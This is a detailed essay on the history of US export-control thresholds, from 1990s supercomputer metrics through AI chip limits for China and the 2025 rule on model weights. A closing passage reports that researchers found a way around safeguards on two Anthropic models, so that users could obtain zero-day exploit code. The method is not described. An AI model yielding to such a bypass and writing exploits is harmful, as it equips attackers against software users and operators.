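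Officials converted the minor thresholds in the regulations by finding a chip with about the same CTP as the old limit, calculating its APP, and rounding up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of a 1980s Intel 386, became 0.00001 WT. The method reversed the order of two limits, converting 12,000 MTOPS to 0.003 WT and 28,000 MTOPS to 0.002 WT.

### The 2006 audit

The 1998 act still required the President to justify the change to Congress, and President Bush sent his report on 3 February 2006. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) concluded that the report did not fully address any of the three subjects the act required: foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security.

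The agencies had collected a great deal of data on availability, but they had not recorded how they got from the data to 0.75 WT, and GAO could not tell why they had preferred that figure to the others they considered. The agencies had also relied on the Top500 list, whose entries come from the computers' owners, makers and other respondents. Commerce answered that experts around the world watched the list, that an exaggerated entry would hurt a manufacturer's reputation, and that the Defense Department had compared the list with its own tests of similar machines. GAO asked how many machines Defense had compared and whether any were in countries of concern, but received no documentation.

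Commerce was probably right that the list was good enough to show that large clusters existed in China, even if a few entries were inflated. But the list alone was not enough to justify setting the threshold at 0.75 WT instead of, say, 0.4 or 1.5, and the auditors had the better argument on that point.

The auditors also pointed out that Commerce could have formally assessed foreign availability. The law did not require this, and Commerce said it would have led to much the same review, using the same list. That seems doubtful, because a ranking of installed computers does not show how many comparable machines foreign makers could supply. In its reply to the auditors, Defense described Japan as the only other producer of high-performance computers, and Japan had agreed to the same threshold. The evidence suggested that other countries could assemble clusters, mostly from parts that anyone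 could buy, which is closer to the Stanford idea of uncontrollability than to foreign availability.

The President's report gave selected examples of military uses. It did not mention that Commerce had licensed 29 computers for countries of concern since the 2002 increase, all under extensive conditions, or that 28 of them would no longer need a licence. Defense replied that many of those computers were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer that is obsolete for the American military may still be useful to another country's military.

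Defense also said that a full list of military applications was impractical because there were so many and computing changed so quickly. Its working group had instead looked at the 94 high-performance systems that the government was using in 2004 for military and nuclear research. This was a sensible way to identify the machines that mattered most to American laboratories, but like the Stanford studies, it covered only American uses. If the requirement was impractical, the administration could have asked Congress to change it, but GAO found no sign that it had.

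### After 2006

Commerce told the auditors that it expected applications to fall for a while and then rise again as computers improved. The Wassenaar members agreed in December 2009 to raise the APP limit. The President sent Congress his justification on 7 February 2011, and the Bureau of Industry and Security then raised the American limit to match. The first APP threshold had lasted about five years, partly because it started so far above ordinary machines. Although APP was a better formula, the limit was still a fixed number that officials had to revise by hand.

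### How much the measure mattered

Officials want to stop particular kinds of work, such as simulating a warhead, but they require licenses for machines above a certain speed. A threshold is therefore useful only to the extent that the measure of speed predicts how well a machine can do that work.

CTP's treatment of vector computers is the clearest example of a measure failing to reflect military value. These machines had the greatest military value but scored too low compared with ordinary ones. APP corrected this for large scientific simulations, but it is a poor guide to other uses. Code-breaking, one of the original reasons for controlling computers, relies mostly on whole-number arithmetic, which APP does not count. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide, a Sun server whose chip has eight whole-number cores and one shared unit for 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of 0.00011 WT,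 about a fourteenth of that of a single Opteron core.

The history of computer export controls also suggests that a good measure of performance is not enough. The errors that critics found in CTP were mostly around a factor of two, and the APP weights changed the ratings of vector machines relative to ordinary ones by a factor of three. But over the six years to 2002, officials raised the threshold for Russian and Chinese military buyers 95-fold. A perfect measure would have changed which machines fell just above or below the threshold, but it would not have stopped companies from selling faster processors by the million or buyers from linking them together.

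In some cases no measure of performance could have made the controls effective, because the work needed so little computing. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray of 958 MTOPS, about a quarter as powerful as the mass-produced multiprocessor Pentium systems of around 2000. Defense told GAO in 2006 that people did national security work on everything from desktop workstations upwards, and that controls could only keep adversaries from the most efficient and reliable machines.

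APP gives a rating of zero to any processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers, however fast it is. Officials had thought that counting arithmetic on shorter numbers made cheap chips look better than they were. The rule became important later because chips for artificial intelligence do most of their work on shorter numbers. Since 2023, American officials have controlled these chips with a different measure, total processing performance, which counts that arithmetic.

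## Thresholds for AI chips sold to China, 2022 to 2026

Before 2022, American officials generally raised the threshold as computers got faster. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected this practice in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said the United States had used a "sliding scale" to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

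On 7 October BIS turned this into regulations. It required licences to send China the most powerful chips for training and running AI models, as well as the equipment Chinese factories would need to make such chips. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* calls this the biggest shift in decades in American policy on exporting technology to China. BIS set the chip limit as a fixed number and did not promise to raise it as other countries caught up.

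In the computer cases, officials mostly treated foreign supply as a limit on what they could control. From 2022 they also tried to hold that supply down by controlling chipmaking equipment. If a Chinese company made a chip as good as an American one, officials might now respond by tightening those equipment controls, whereas in 1989 they would have had a reason to decontrol the American product.

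### Total processing performance and performance density

The 2022 limit applied to chips that calculated above a certain speed and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia avoided it with the H800, a version of its H100 with the same calculating speed but slower links. In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed to identify restricted chips, kept the limit on calculating speed and added one on performance density, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).

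BIS measures a chip's calculating speed as total processing performance (TPP). AI models mostly need one operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. TPP is the chip's theoretical maximum number of these operations per second, in trillions, doubled because each operation has two steps, then multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 can do about 494.75 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. It can do twice as many on 8-bit numbers, but each counts half as much, so the TPP is the same. Unlike the 2006 formula, TPP therefore fully counts a chip's work on short numbers.

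Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.4. Under the 2023 rule, a chip for data centres comes under the strictest control if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

The density limit stops designers from avoiding the TPP limit by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia divided the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. BIS also created a band just below these limits, in which an exporter has to notify the government before selling. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls this band a "gray zone". The band starts at a TPP of 2,400 for most chips, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least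 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 limit | Sales to China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.5 | Stopped in April 2025, permitted again from July 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,832 | 3.3 | Officials review each application |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 4.4 | Officials review each application |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 7.5 | Officials normally refuse |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 11.3 | Officials normally refuse |

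Because the limit is fixed, the gap grows with each generation of American chips. The H100, which was new in 2022, has 3.3 times the permitted TPP, and the B300 has more than 11 times.

### The H20 and the claims about Huawei

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the grey zone, and its density of about 2.9 is also just too low for the rule to cover. However, it moves data to and from its memory faster than the H100 does. TPP does not measure this speed, which matters a lot when a chip is running a trained model.

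The Trump administration banned H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earth minerals, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and almost seven times that of the H20.

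*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) describes a more general justification from David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy. He thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which would give Washington some leverage, than for the controls to push China into building its own. He believed the controls had already helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon take customers from American companies.

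This resembles the foreign availability argument, but it is a prediction. Sacks was saying that China would eventually make a comparable product if Americans refused to sell, much as William Reinsch had warned about computers in 1998. The prediction may be right, but nobody can check it when the decision is made, and the administration does not appear to have published a formal finding of foreign availability for either chip.

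On the evidence available in 2025, Huawei's chips would probably have failed the foreign availability test. Lutnick testified that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on competition with China, compared this with the about 14 million AI chips that American companies were deploying. He also questioned the quality of Huawei's chips, citing a Financial Times report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had failed to train its newest model on them because of persistent technical problems. Moolenaar was arguing for tighter limits and chose evidence that supported them, but the production estimate came from Lutnick's department, which had just let H20 sales resume.

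### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications to export certain chips to China case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse them. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The AMD MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, is just under the TPP limit. BIS seems to have set that limit to fit products already on the market, as officials did with the 32-processor servers in 2002.

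BIS also limited the volume, and according to Khawam, a company can ship China at most half as many of each chip as it sells in the United States. If American customers buy a million H200s, Nvidia can send China up to 500,000. Exporters must certify that their Chinese customers check who uses the chips, to keep the chips from the Chinese military. The United States also collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips pass through the country on their way from the factory in Taiwan.

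Khawam estimated that the volume cap would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories would probably make in 2026. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security thought the certifications would be hard to verify because a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China. Lutnick responded to critics of the rule by saying that Nvidia "must live with" the licence terms. But the terms depend on what the Chinese buyer reports, and the 1996 rule had a similar weakness.

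In November 2026 Representative Brian Mast published the licence data in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS had approved 879,868. Of the approved chips, 272,000, or about 31 per cent, were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

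US approval did not guarantee that chips would reach Chinese buyers. Chinese officials had already told companies not to buy the H20, and they restricted imports of the H200 too. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), although several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained around 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

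Beijing's refusals weaken Sacks's argument, because American companies cannot keep Chinese customers dependent on their chips if the Chinese government will not let those customers buy them. The requests for 3.4 million American chips equally weaken the claim that Chinese chips are already an adequate substitute. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the refusals were almost certainly a negotiating tactic, because Chinese companies were short of computing power. If he is right, Beijing might let in many more chips later, and the volume cap would matter more than it did in 2026.

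### Tying the limit to Chinese production

Moolenaar proposed a compromise between a fixed limit and the administration's approach. In a letter to Lutnick on 25 August 2025, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he asked for a "rolling technical threshold". Under it, American companies could sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the best chip China could make "at a commercially relevant scale". BIS would set the limit using four measures it already had, which were TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth. Each year the intelligence agencies would assess what chips China could make and how many.

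Unlike most earlier proposals for a moving threshold, Moolenaar's would follow China's own chip production, so progress at Nvidia would not raise the limit. He criticized selling China the "fourth best chip" or one with half the performance of the newest, because China's allowance would then grow whenever American chips improved.

He also wanted to limit China's total AI computing power to 10 per cent of the American total, counting the chips China made as well as those it bought. He warned that large numbers of chips below the threshold might otherwise defeat the controls.

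In April 2026 Moolenaar introduced a bill with more exact numbers, the Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) says that companies could export chips with up to 110 per cent of the performance of chips an adversary already makes in meaningful quantities, which could mean enough to meet at least 25 per cent of its annual demand. Officials would normally refuse a licence if the sale would raise the amount of hardware adversaries control above 5 per cent of the American total. Exporters would also have to certify that their sales did not leave American customers short.

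### What counts as production at scale

Suppose Chinese companies want 2 million AI chips a year. A Chinese manufacturer makes 300,000 of its best chip, the Cedar, which has a TPP of 12,000, and 700,000 of an older one, the Willow, with a TPP of 5,000. Under the 25 per cent definition, a chip counts only if at least 500,000 are made a year. Only the Willow qualifies, so Americans can export chips with a TPP of up to 5,500.

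If officials instead put Chinese demand at 1 million, the bar falls to 250,000, the Cedar qualifies, and the export limit rises to a TPP of 13,200. The limit is then 2.4 times as high, even though Chinese factories are making the same chips. The H200 would be too powerful under either estimate, but a new American chip with a TPP of 10,000 would be legal only under the lower one.

The result depends heavily on how officials measure demand. They could count the chips Chinese companies actually buy, the chips they order, or the chips they would buy if supply were unlimited. With the 3.4 million chips in the licence requests as a rough measure of demand, a quarter would be 850,000, more than four times Huawei's projected output of all Ascend chips in 2025. On that basis, Huawei's best chip would not have counted. The requests may exaggerate demand, since companies often ask for more than they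 expect to get, but they also cover only six months and leave out purchases of Chinese chips.

Moolenaar's definition is still better than the vendor count that Commerce relied on in 1989, because the SCALE Act would require someone to estimate production and compare it with a stated share of demand. A few impressive Chinese prototypes or a launch announcement would not raise the limit.

But unlike the foreign availability test, it does not require enough supply to make the control ineffective. If Chinese factories meet only a quarter of demand, American chips no better than the Chinese ones would still give China more computing power. The limit on total hardware is meant to prevent this. In the example, sales might reach that limit after a few hundred thousand American chips, however modest each one was.

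If Huawei learns to mass-produce a better chip, American companies can sell better chips to China, but fewer of them, because Huawei's output counts towards China's total. Once China reaches the cap on that total through its own production, officials would normally refuse any further sale, even of a chip far below the performance limit.

### Objections to the rolling threshold

Opponents of chip sales thought the proposal too generous. According to Inside Trade's *Moolenaar AI chip export idea eyed cautiously; groups await 'diffusion rule' successor* (2025), a tech group praised it, but security advocates renewed their calls for strict prohibitions. One objection was that China was determined not to depend on American chips, so a plan to keep it dependent was unlikely to work. China's restrictions on H20 and H200 imports support this objection. After the January rule, McGuire argued that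 the only sensible policy was to ban all AI chip exports to China.

People who accept Sacks's argument have the opposite complaint. If American companies can sell only what Huawei already makes, plus 10 per cent, they enter the market after Huawei has won its customers, and slightly faster chips may not win them back. Moolenaar's answer was to let Chinese customers rent American chips through American cloud companies, under the same performance limit, so that the companies could check who their customers were and what they were running. He also thought Huawei was so far behind that Chinese developers would have no real alternative to American chips for the foreseeable future. But if so, they need American chips however strict the limit is, which weakens the case for selling chips to discourage Huawei.

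Reliable evidence is also hard to get. In 2002, officials relied on forecasts from companies that wanted a higher threshold. Intelligence agencies have no commercial interest in the threshold, but Chinese manufacturers have no reason to tell them their true output, and outsiders could not check a classified estimate. The SCALE Act would help by requiring Commerce to publish its measures of Chinese capability.

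Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, which his committee passed by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, takes the fixed approach. BIS would have to refuse licences for any chip substantially more powerful than the H200. For chips around the H200's level, Congress would get 30 days to block a sale. BIS would automatically refuse licences for any chip in that range first marketed after 1 January 2026, a rule meant to stop companies from designing another H20. Officials could not change the thresholds for at least two years after sending Congress a required AI strategy, and then only if they determined that the change would not harm national security. Khawam warns that a ban written into law can outlast the reasons for it, as the requirement to use MTOPS did after 1998.

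### From the single chip to total computing power

These performance limits applied to individual chips and did not restrain Chinese companies that rented computing power abroad. Southeast Asian data centres bought large numbers of advanced American chips, and some of these centres served Chinese customers. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

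BIS responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will give companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100 or H200 chips, or 223 of the newer B300s, would exceed this limit. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model in 2024, about 2.7 times the limit.

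BIS first limited total quantities in January 2025, under a Biden administration rule that also covered model weights. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes caps on the chips that many countries could receive, and an exception for customers buying up to 26.9 million TPP a year. The Trump administration never enforced that rule and rescinded it in the November rule. The new threshold is less than half the old exception's limit, but it applies to the computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese and other restricted customers, not to chips shipped to a buyer.

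The November rule also reverses the way officials had treated clusters on ordinary networks, whose ratings did not rise with their size under the 2006 formula. BIS adds up every covered chip, including those in separate data centres that pool their work over a network. This is more practical than it would have been in 2006 because officials do not have to track ordinary servers, only expensive chips that are already controlled and that data centres buy in bulk.

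Sellers must now find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the prohibited use. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. BIS exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, if the exporter reports it, and reviews other licence applications individually.

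National Law Review points out that the limit does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have not been exported. A Chinese company could apparently also rent 700 H100s at each of several foreign data centres, as long as the sites were not linked and restricted customers did not push any site over the limit.

It is also unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose all of the rule. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider sends the user no chip, software or technology, and supported a bill to give it more power. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) explain. BIS now also says that a 2023 rule already required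 a licence for exports to a data centre where a restricted company was the main remote user. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that some companies had read the 2023 rule more narrowly, and that BIS advised them to disclose their violations.

In the same rule, BIS required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on to China. It exempted American-owned recipients if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS is trying to keep the chips controllable in the Stanford study's sense, and the evidence on that is mixed. AI servers should be easier to track than the workstations of the 1990s because they are expensive and bulky, with one Nvidia system weighing nearly two tons. But they sell in very large numbers and pass through intermediaries. In March 2026 American prosecutors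 charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China.

Nvidia has built software that customers can choose to use and that can indicate which country a chip is operating in. Some members of Congress want to make such checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which Nvidia opposes. Reuters reported in late November that Congress might include the measure in the annual defence bill it expected to pass in December.

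## The 2025 US rule on model weights

The January 2025 rule that capped chip exports also contained the first American export control on model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), added entry 4E091 to the control list. The entry covered the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion multiplications and additions. In deciding which models to leave out, officials relied heavily on what people could already get without American permission.

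### Why BIS chose the weights

A model's design and supporting code are often public, and competitors can often reverse engineer what isn't. Weights are much harder to reproduce, because training them takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months. A government or terrorist group that stole the weights would skip the most expensive step. It could also more easily remove the safeguards that developers add to stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

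BIS worried that a single theft of model weights would be very hard to reverse, because the thief could copy the file and send it anywhere. But it put no new restrictions on selling access to a model over the internet. A company in Brazil, for example, could keep using the most advanced American models through an app or a programming interface while the weights stayed on a server elsewhere.

### Counting training operations

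BIS used training operations as a proxy for what a model can do. It explained the count with a simple network layer that has *I* inputs and *O* outputs, and therefore N = I × O weights. Processing one data point takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working backwards through the layer to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so training on D data points takes 6ND operations.

Training a language model with 500 billion weights on 35 trillion word fragments takes roughly 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³) = 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough for the control to apply. An Nvidia H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 10,000 of them would need almost four months, and real training runs are slower.

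Developers had to count later training, such as fine-tuning a finished model for a particular task, but not data collection and preparation. BIS also anticipated that a developer might train a small model on text generated by a larger one, which can pass on some of the larger model's abilities with relatively little computation. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data and, if the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations that trained it.

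Suppose a company trains a small model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 40 per cent of them on text from its own closed model. Training the closed model took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and generating the text took 10²⁴. The small model's total is the sum of all three, 1.81 × 10²⁶, so the control applies. If the text came from an open-weight model instead, the total would be 3.1 × 10²⁵ and the company could export the small model freely.

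### Where the weights could go

BIS required a licence for every destination, but made an exception for 18 allies. Most were in Western Europe, and the others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The list left out Poland and Portugal, although both belong to NATO.

Suppose an American developer has a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and no open-weight model comes close to it.

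| What the developer does with the weights | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| Stores them with a German company in Germany | No licence, if the facility meets security conditions |
| Stores them with a German company in Brazil | No licence, if the facility meets security conditions |
| Sends them to a Brazilian company in Brazil | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse |
| Sends them to anyone in China | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse |
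| Keeps them at home and sells access over the internet | No licence |
| Publishes them for anyone to download | No licence |

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the regulation's security conditions in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. The company had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, vet its staff, have an outside assessor certify its security every year, and limit how much data could leave through each connection to the weights. Any connection fast enough to leak the whole file within six months, which for two terabytes of weights means about 127 kilobytes a second or more, had to go through a narrow, reviewed interface.

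Export rules can also treat letting a foreign employee see controlled technology as an export to that person's country. BIS exempted employees of American or allied companies, so a Chinese engineer at an American AI company could keep working with its weights.

BIS claimed authority over many foreign models too. If a French company trained a closed model in France with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on chips made with American technology, it would need a licence from BIS to send the weights to a Brazilian partner. BIS said many foreign developers were using such chips, and that nobody could train at this scale without advanced chips.

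BIS added a warning sign to its guidance for exporters about foreign companies that rented American computing power. For example, a cloud company that helped a Brazilian customer train such a model should ask whether the customer meant to take the weights to Brazil and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply.

### Models that were already available

BIS imposed the control for "regional stability", which its rules treat separately from national security. The formal foreign availability test therefore apparently did not apply, and BIS issued no finding under it. But its reasons for not controlling weaker models were similar to those in the computer cases.

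The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two reasons for not controlling the weights of models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Developers already stored the weights around the world, and foreign sources offered such models, so "imposing controls on such models would be ineffective". The second reason is foreign availability in the old sense, while the first is closer to uncontrollability in the Stanford study's sense.

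BIS left these models uncontrolled even though it thought some had "shown concerning capabilities". As in William Reinsch's 1998 remarks on office PCs, the danger did not justify a control that could not prevent it. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with 10²⁶ operations, to make it significantly easier to threaten national security. In the Stanford study's terms, BIS was placing the limit of controllability and the first important military uses at the same point. That would be convenient for BIS, and it may have been roughly right, but BIS named no foreign model to support its claim and did not explain why the boundary of what was available should fall at such a round number.

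BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. Anyone in the world could download the open model, so an adversary would have "no incentive to divert" a weaker closed one. Unlike the 1979 test, this exemption did not depend on a foreign supplier. If an American company published the best open-weight model, its competitors could export weaker closed models.

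### Note 2 and the moving line

BIS put this exemption into the control list as Note 2 to the entry. It excluded any model trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the most advanced published model. To estimate that number, officials would judge capability by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" (standard tests of what models can do) and assume that the developer used the most efficient published training methods. A closed model therefore needed a licence only if its training operations reached both 10²⁶ and that number.

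Note 2 sets a threshold that rises with the best model anyone can download. When BIS wrote it, nobody knew of an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the note probably had no immediate effect and would start to matter only once such a model was released.

Suppose the best open-weight model, Hazel, scores 70 on the combined benchmarks. Engineers estimate that training a model to that score with the most efficient published methods would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The threshold then rises from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how many Hazel's developer used.

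A year later, researchers publish a method that halves the operations needed, to 1.5 × 10²⁶. The threshold stays at 3 × 10²⁶, because BIS specified that it should not fall as methods improve, so that exporters could rely on it. Then another developer publishes a model that scores 80. Reaching that score with the new method would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold rises to that number. If the new method needed only 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations for that score, the threshold would stay at 3 × 10²⁶, even though the best open-weight model had improved.

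However, a more efficient developer needs fewer operations to reach the same capability. The table shows four closed models for the case where Hazel is the best open-weight model and the threshold is 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Closed model | Training operations | Benchmark score | Licence needed under Note 2 | Better than Hazel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 × 10²⁶ | 64 | No | No |
| Birch | 2 × 10²⁶, using secret methods | 78 | No | Yes |
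| Elm | 4 × 10²⁶, used wastefully | 66 | Yes | No |
| Oak | 5 × 10²⁶ | 82 | Yes | Yes |

In the introduction to the rule, BIS described the exemption as covering closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. By that description, Birch should need a licence, since a thief would gain something from it, and Elm should not. But the text of the control list, which exporters would have had to follow, compares training operations, so it exempts Birch and requires a licence for Elm. BIS knew that developers like Birch's existed. It said that closed models were ahead partly because their developers had secret methods that got more out of the same computing power.

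Reading "the number needed" as the number this particular developer would need fits the rule's purpose better but not its wording, which refers to published methods. Under that reading, Birch would be over the threshold if its developer could match Hazel with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Each company would also have its own threshold, and officials would have to learn the company's trade secrets to set it.

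An exporter did not have to estimate N alone. It could rely on any published guidance from BIS, or any published technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models. Otherwise it could ask BIS to classify its model. Officials would still have been estimating the computation needed for a training run that nobody had carried out, and reasonable estimates could easily differ. If one expert put N at 2.5 × 10²⁶ and another at 4.5 × 10²⁶, they would disagree about whether Elm needed a licence.

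Still, Note 2 improved on the 1990s approach in one respect. Its reference was a model that anyone could download and test, rather than a forecast of what manufacturers would sell the following year.

### Further training of open-weight models

The rule also covered the case where a company downloaded an open-weight model, trained it further and did not publish the result. Note 1 exempted published weights, and it exempted models derived from them unless the further training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the Note 2 number, whichever was higher.

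In the introduction to the same rule, BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, so summaries based on the introduction will give a different allowance from the one in the control list. The control list is the regulation itself, and its figure is also more plausible, since 2.5 × 10²⁵ is exactly 25 per cent of 10²⁶.

In the Hazel example, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the 25 per cent allowance is 7.5 × 10²⁵. A company could use 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train Hazel further on its own data about software vulnerabilities and export the result without a licence. If it used 8 × 10²⁵, it would lose this exemption and have to count all the operations, including those originally used to train Hazel.

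BIS wanted to protect people who adapt open-weight models for ordinary purposes, most of whom use far less computing power than the 6 × 10²⁵ operations the rule allowed. But a skilled company could use that much training to make a model clearly better than Hazel at something dangerous. The allowance also grew with the threshold, so whenever better open-weight models raised the threshold, companies could add more secret training on top.

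### Objections and replies

According to Mondaq, several prominent AI and technology companies said the rule would hinder American business without addressing the security concerns, while other AI companies supported it. They probably disagreed mostly about the chip caps, but the weights control also had weaknesses.

The exemption for open weights could make the control ineffective. In the earlier example, the American developer could not normally send its weights to one Brazilian company, but it could post them on a public website, where both the Brazilian company and the Chinese army could download them. BIS allowed this deliberately, and it wrote in the regulation's data centre guidelines, reproduced by AGORA, that none of the provisions should prevent the intentional publication of weights.

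BIS replied that the companies with the most advanced closed models guarded their weights and had obvious commercial reasons to keep doing so. It judged that the best open-weight models were less powerful, and that closed weights were therefore still worth protecting. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks "for now". Small research groups could use them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, small companies had built many of the best translation tools on them, and governments could test them directly. BIS said it would keep watching the risks.

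These replies work well for models that are already public, because requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download achieves nothing. They work less well for unpublished models. If an American company is about to release weights better than any others available, an adversary cannot get the same thing elsewhere, so availability is no reason to allow the release. BIS had to rely on its judgment that the benefits outweighed the risks, and it offered little evidence for that beyond examples of the benefits. The release would also raise the Note 2 line for everybody else, so one developer's decision could decontrol its competitors' models, much as officials in the 1990s could make computers uncontrollable by letting companies sell more of them.

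How much the exemption weakened the control depended on how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones, which BIS did not measure in the rule. If the gap was small, Note 2 would have exempted most closed models, so the control would have protected little but also imposed little burden. BIS expected foreign sources to keep offering more powerful models, and did not claim it could maintain the gap permanently. It wanted time to understand each generation and develop safeguards before the weights spread. It applied similar reasoning to chips, allowing approved data centre companies enough computing power in each country to stay about 12 months behind the largest training clusters.

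A more technical objection is that training operations are a poor measure of capability. BIS cited research showing that more computing power gives a better model when the design stays the same, but designs vary between companies and change over the several years the threshold had to cover. As methods improve, models trained just below 10²⁶ operations get better every year and still need no licence. The count also leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer questions after training.

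BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them. Counting operations is practical because developers decide how many to use before training and so know in advance whether the control will apply. An auditor can also check the count against the chips and time used. A benchmark score is available only once the model is finished, and a developer can stay under a limit by making its model do badly on the test. Officials chose the 2006 computer formula for similar reasons.

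A count of training operations seems reasonable as a first filter, since a model trained with a hundred times fewer operations than the leading models is unlikely to match them.

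## Controls on AI models by the United States and China in 2026

The 2025 rule's entry for model weights was still in the regulations in June 2026 but was not being enforced, according to National Law Review. That month, Commerce officials decided that two American models were too dangerous for foreigners to use, and they wrote a letter to the developer instead of using the entry.

### The letters to Anthropic

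Anthropic, an American developer of closed-weight models, had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only days earlier. According to Mondaq, a US company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. With it, a user could get a model to find software flaws unknown to the software's makers and write working code to exploit them.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

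In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with additional safeguards.

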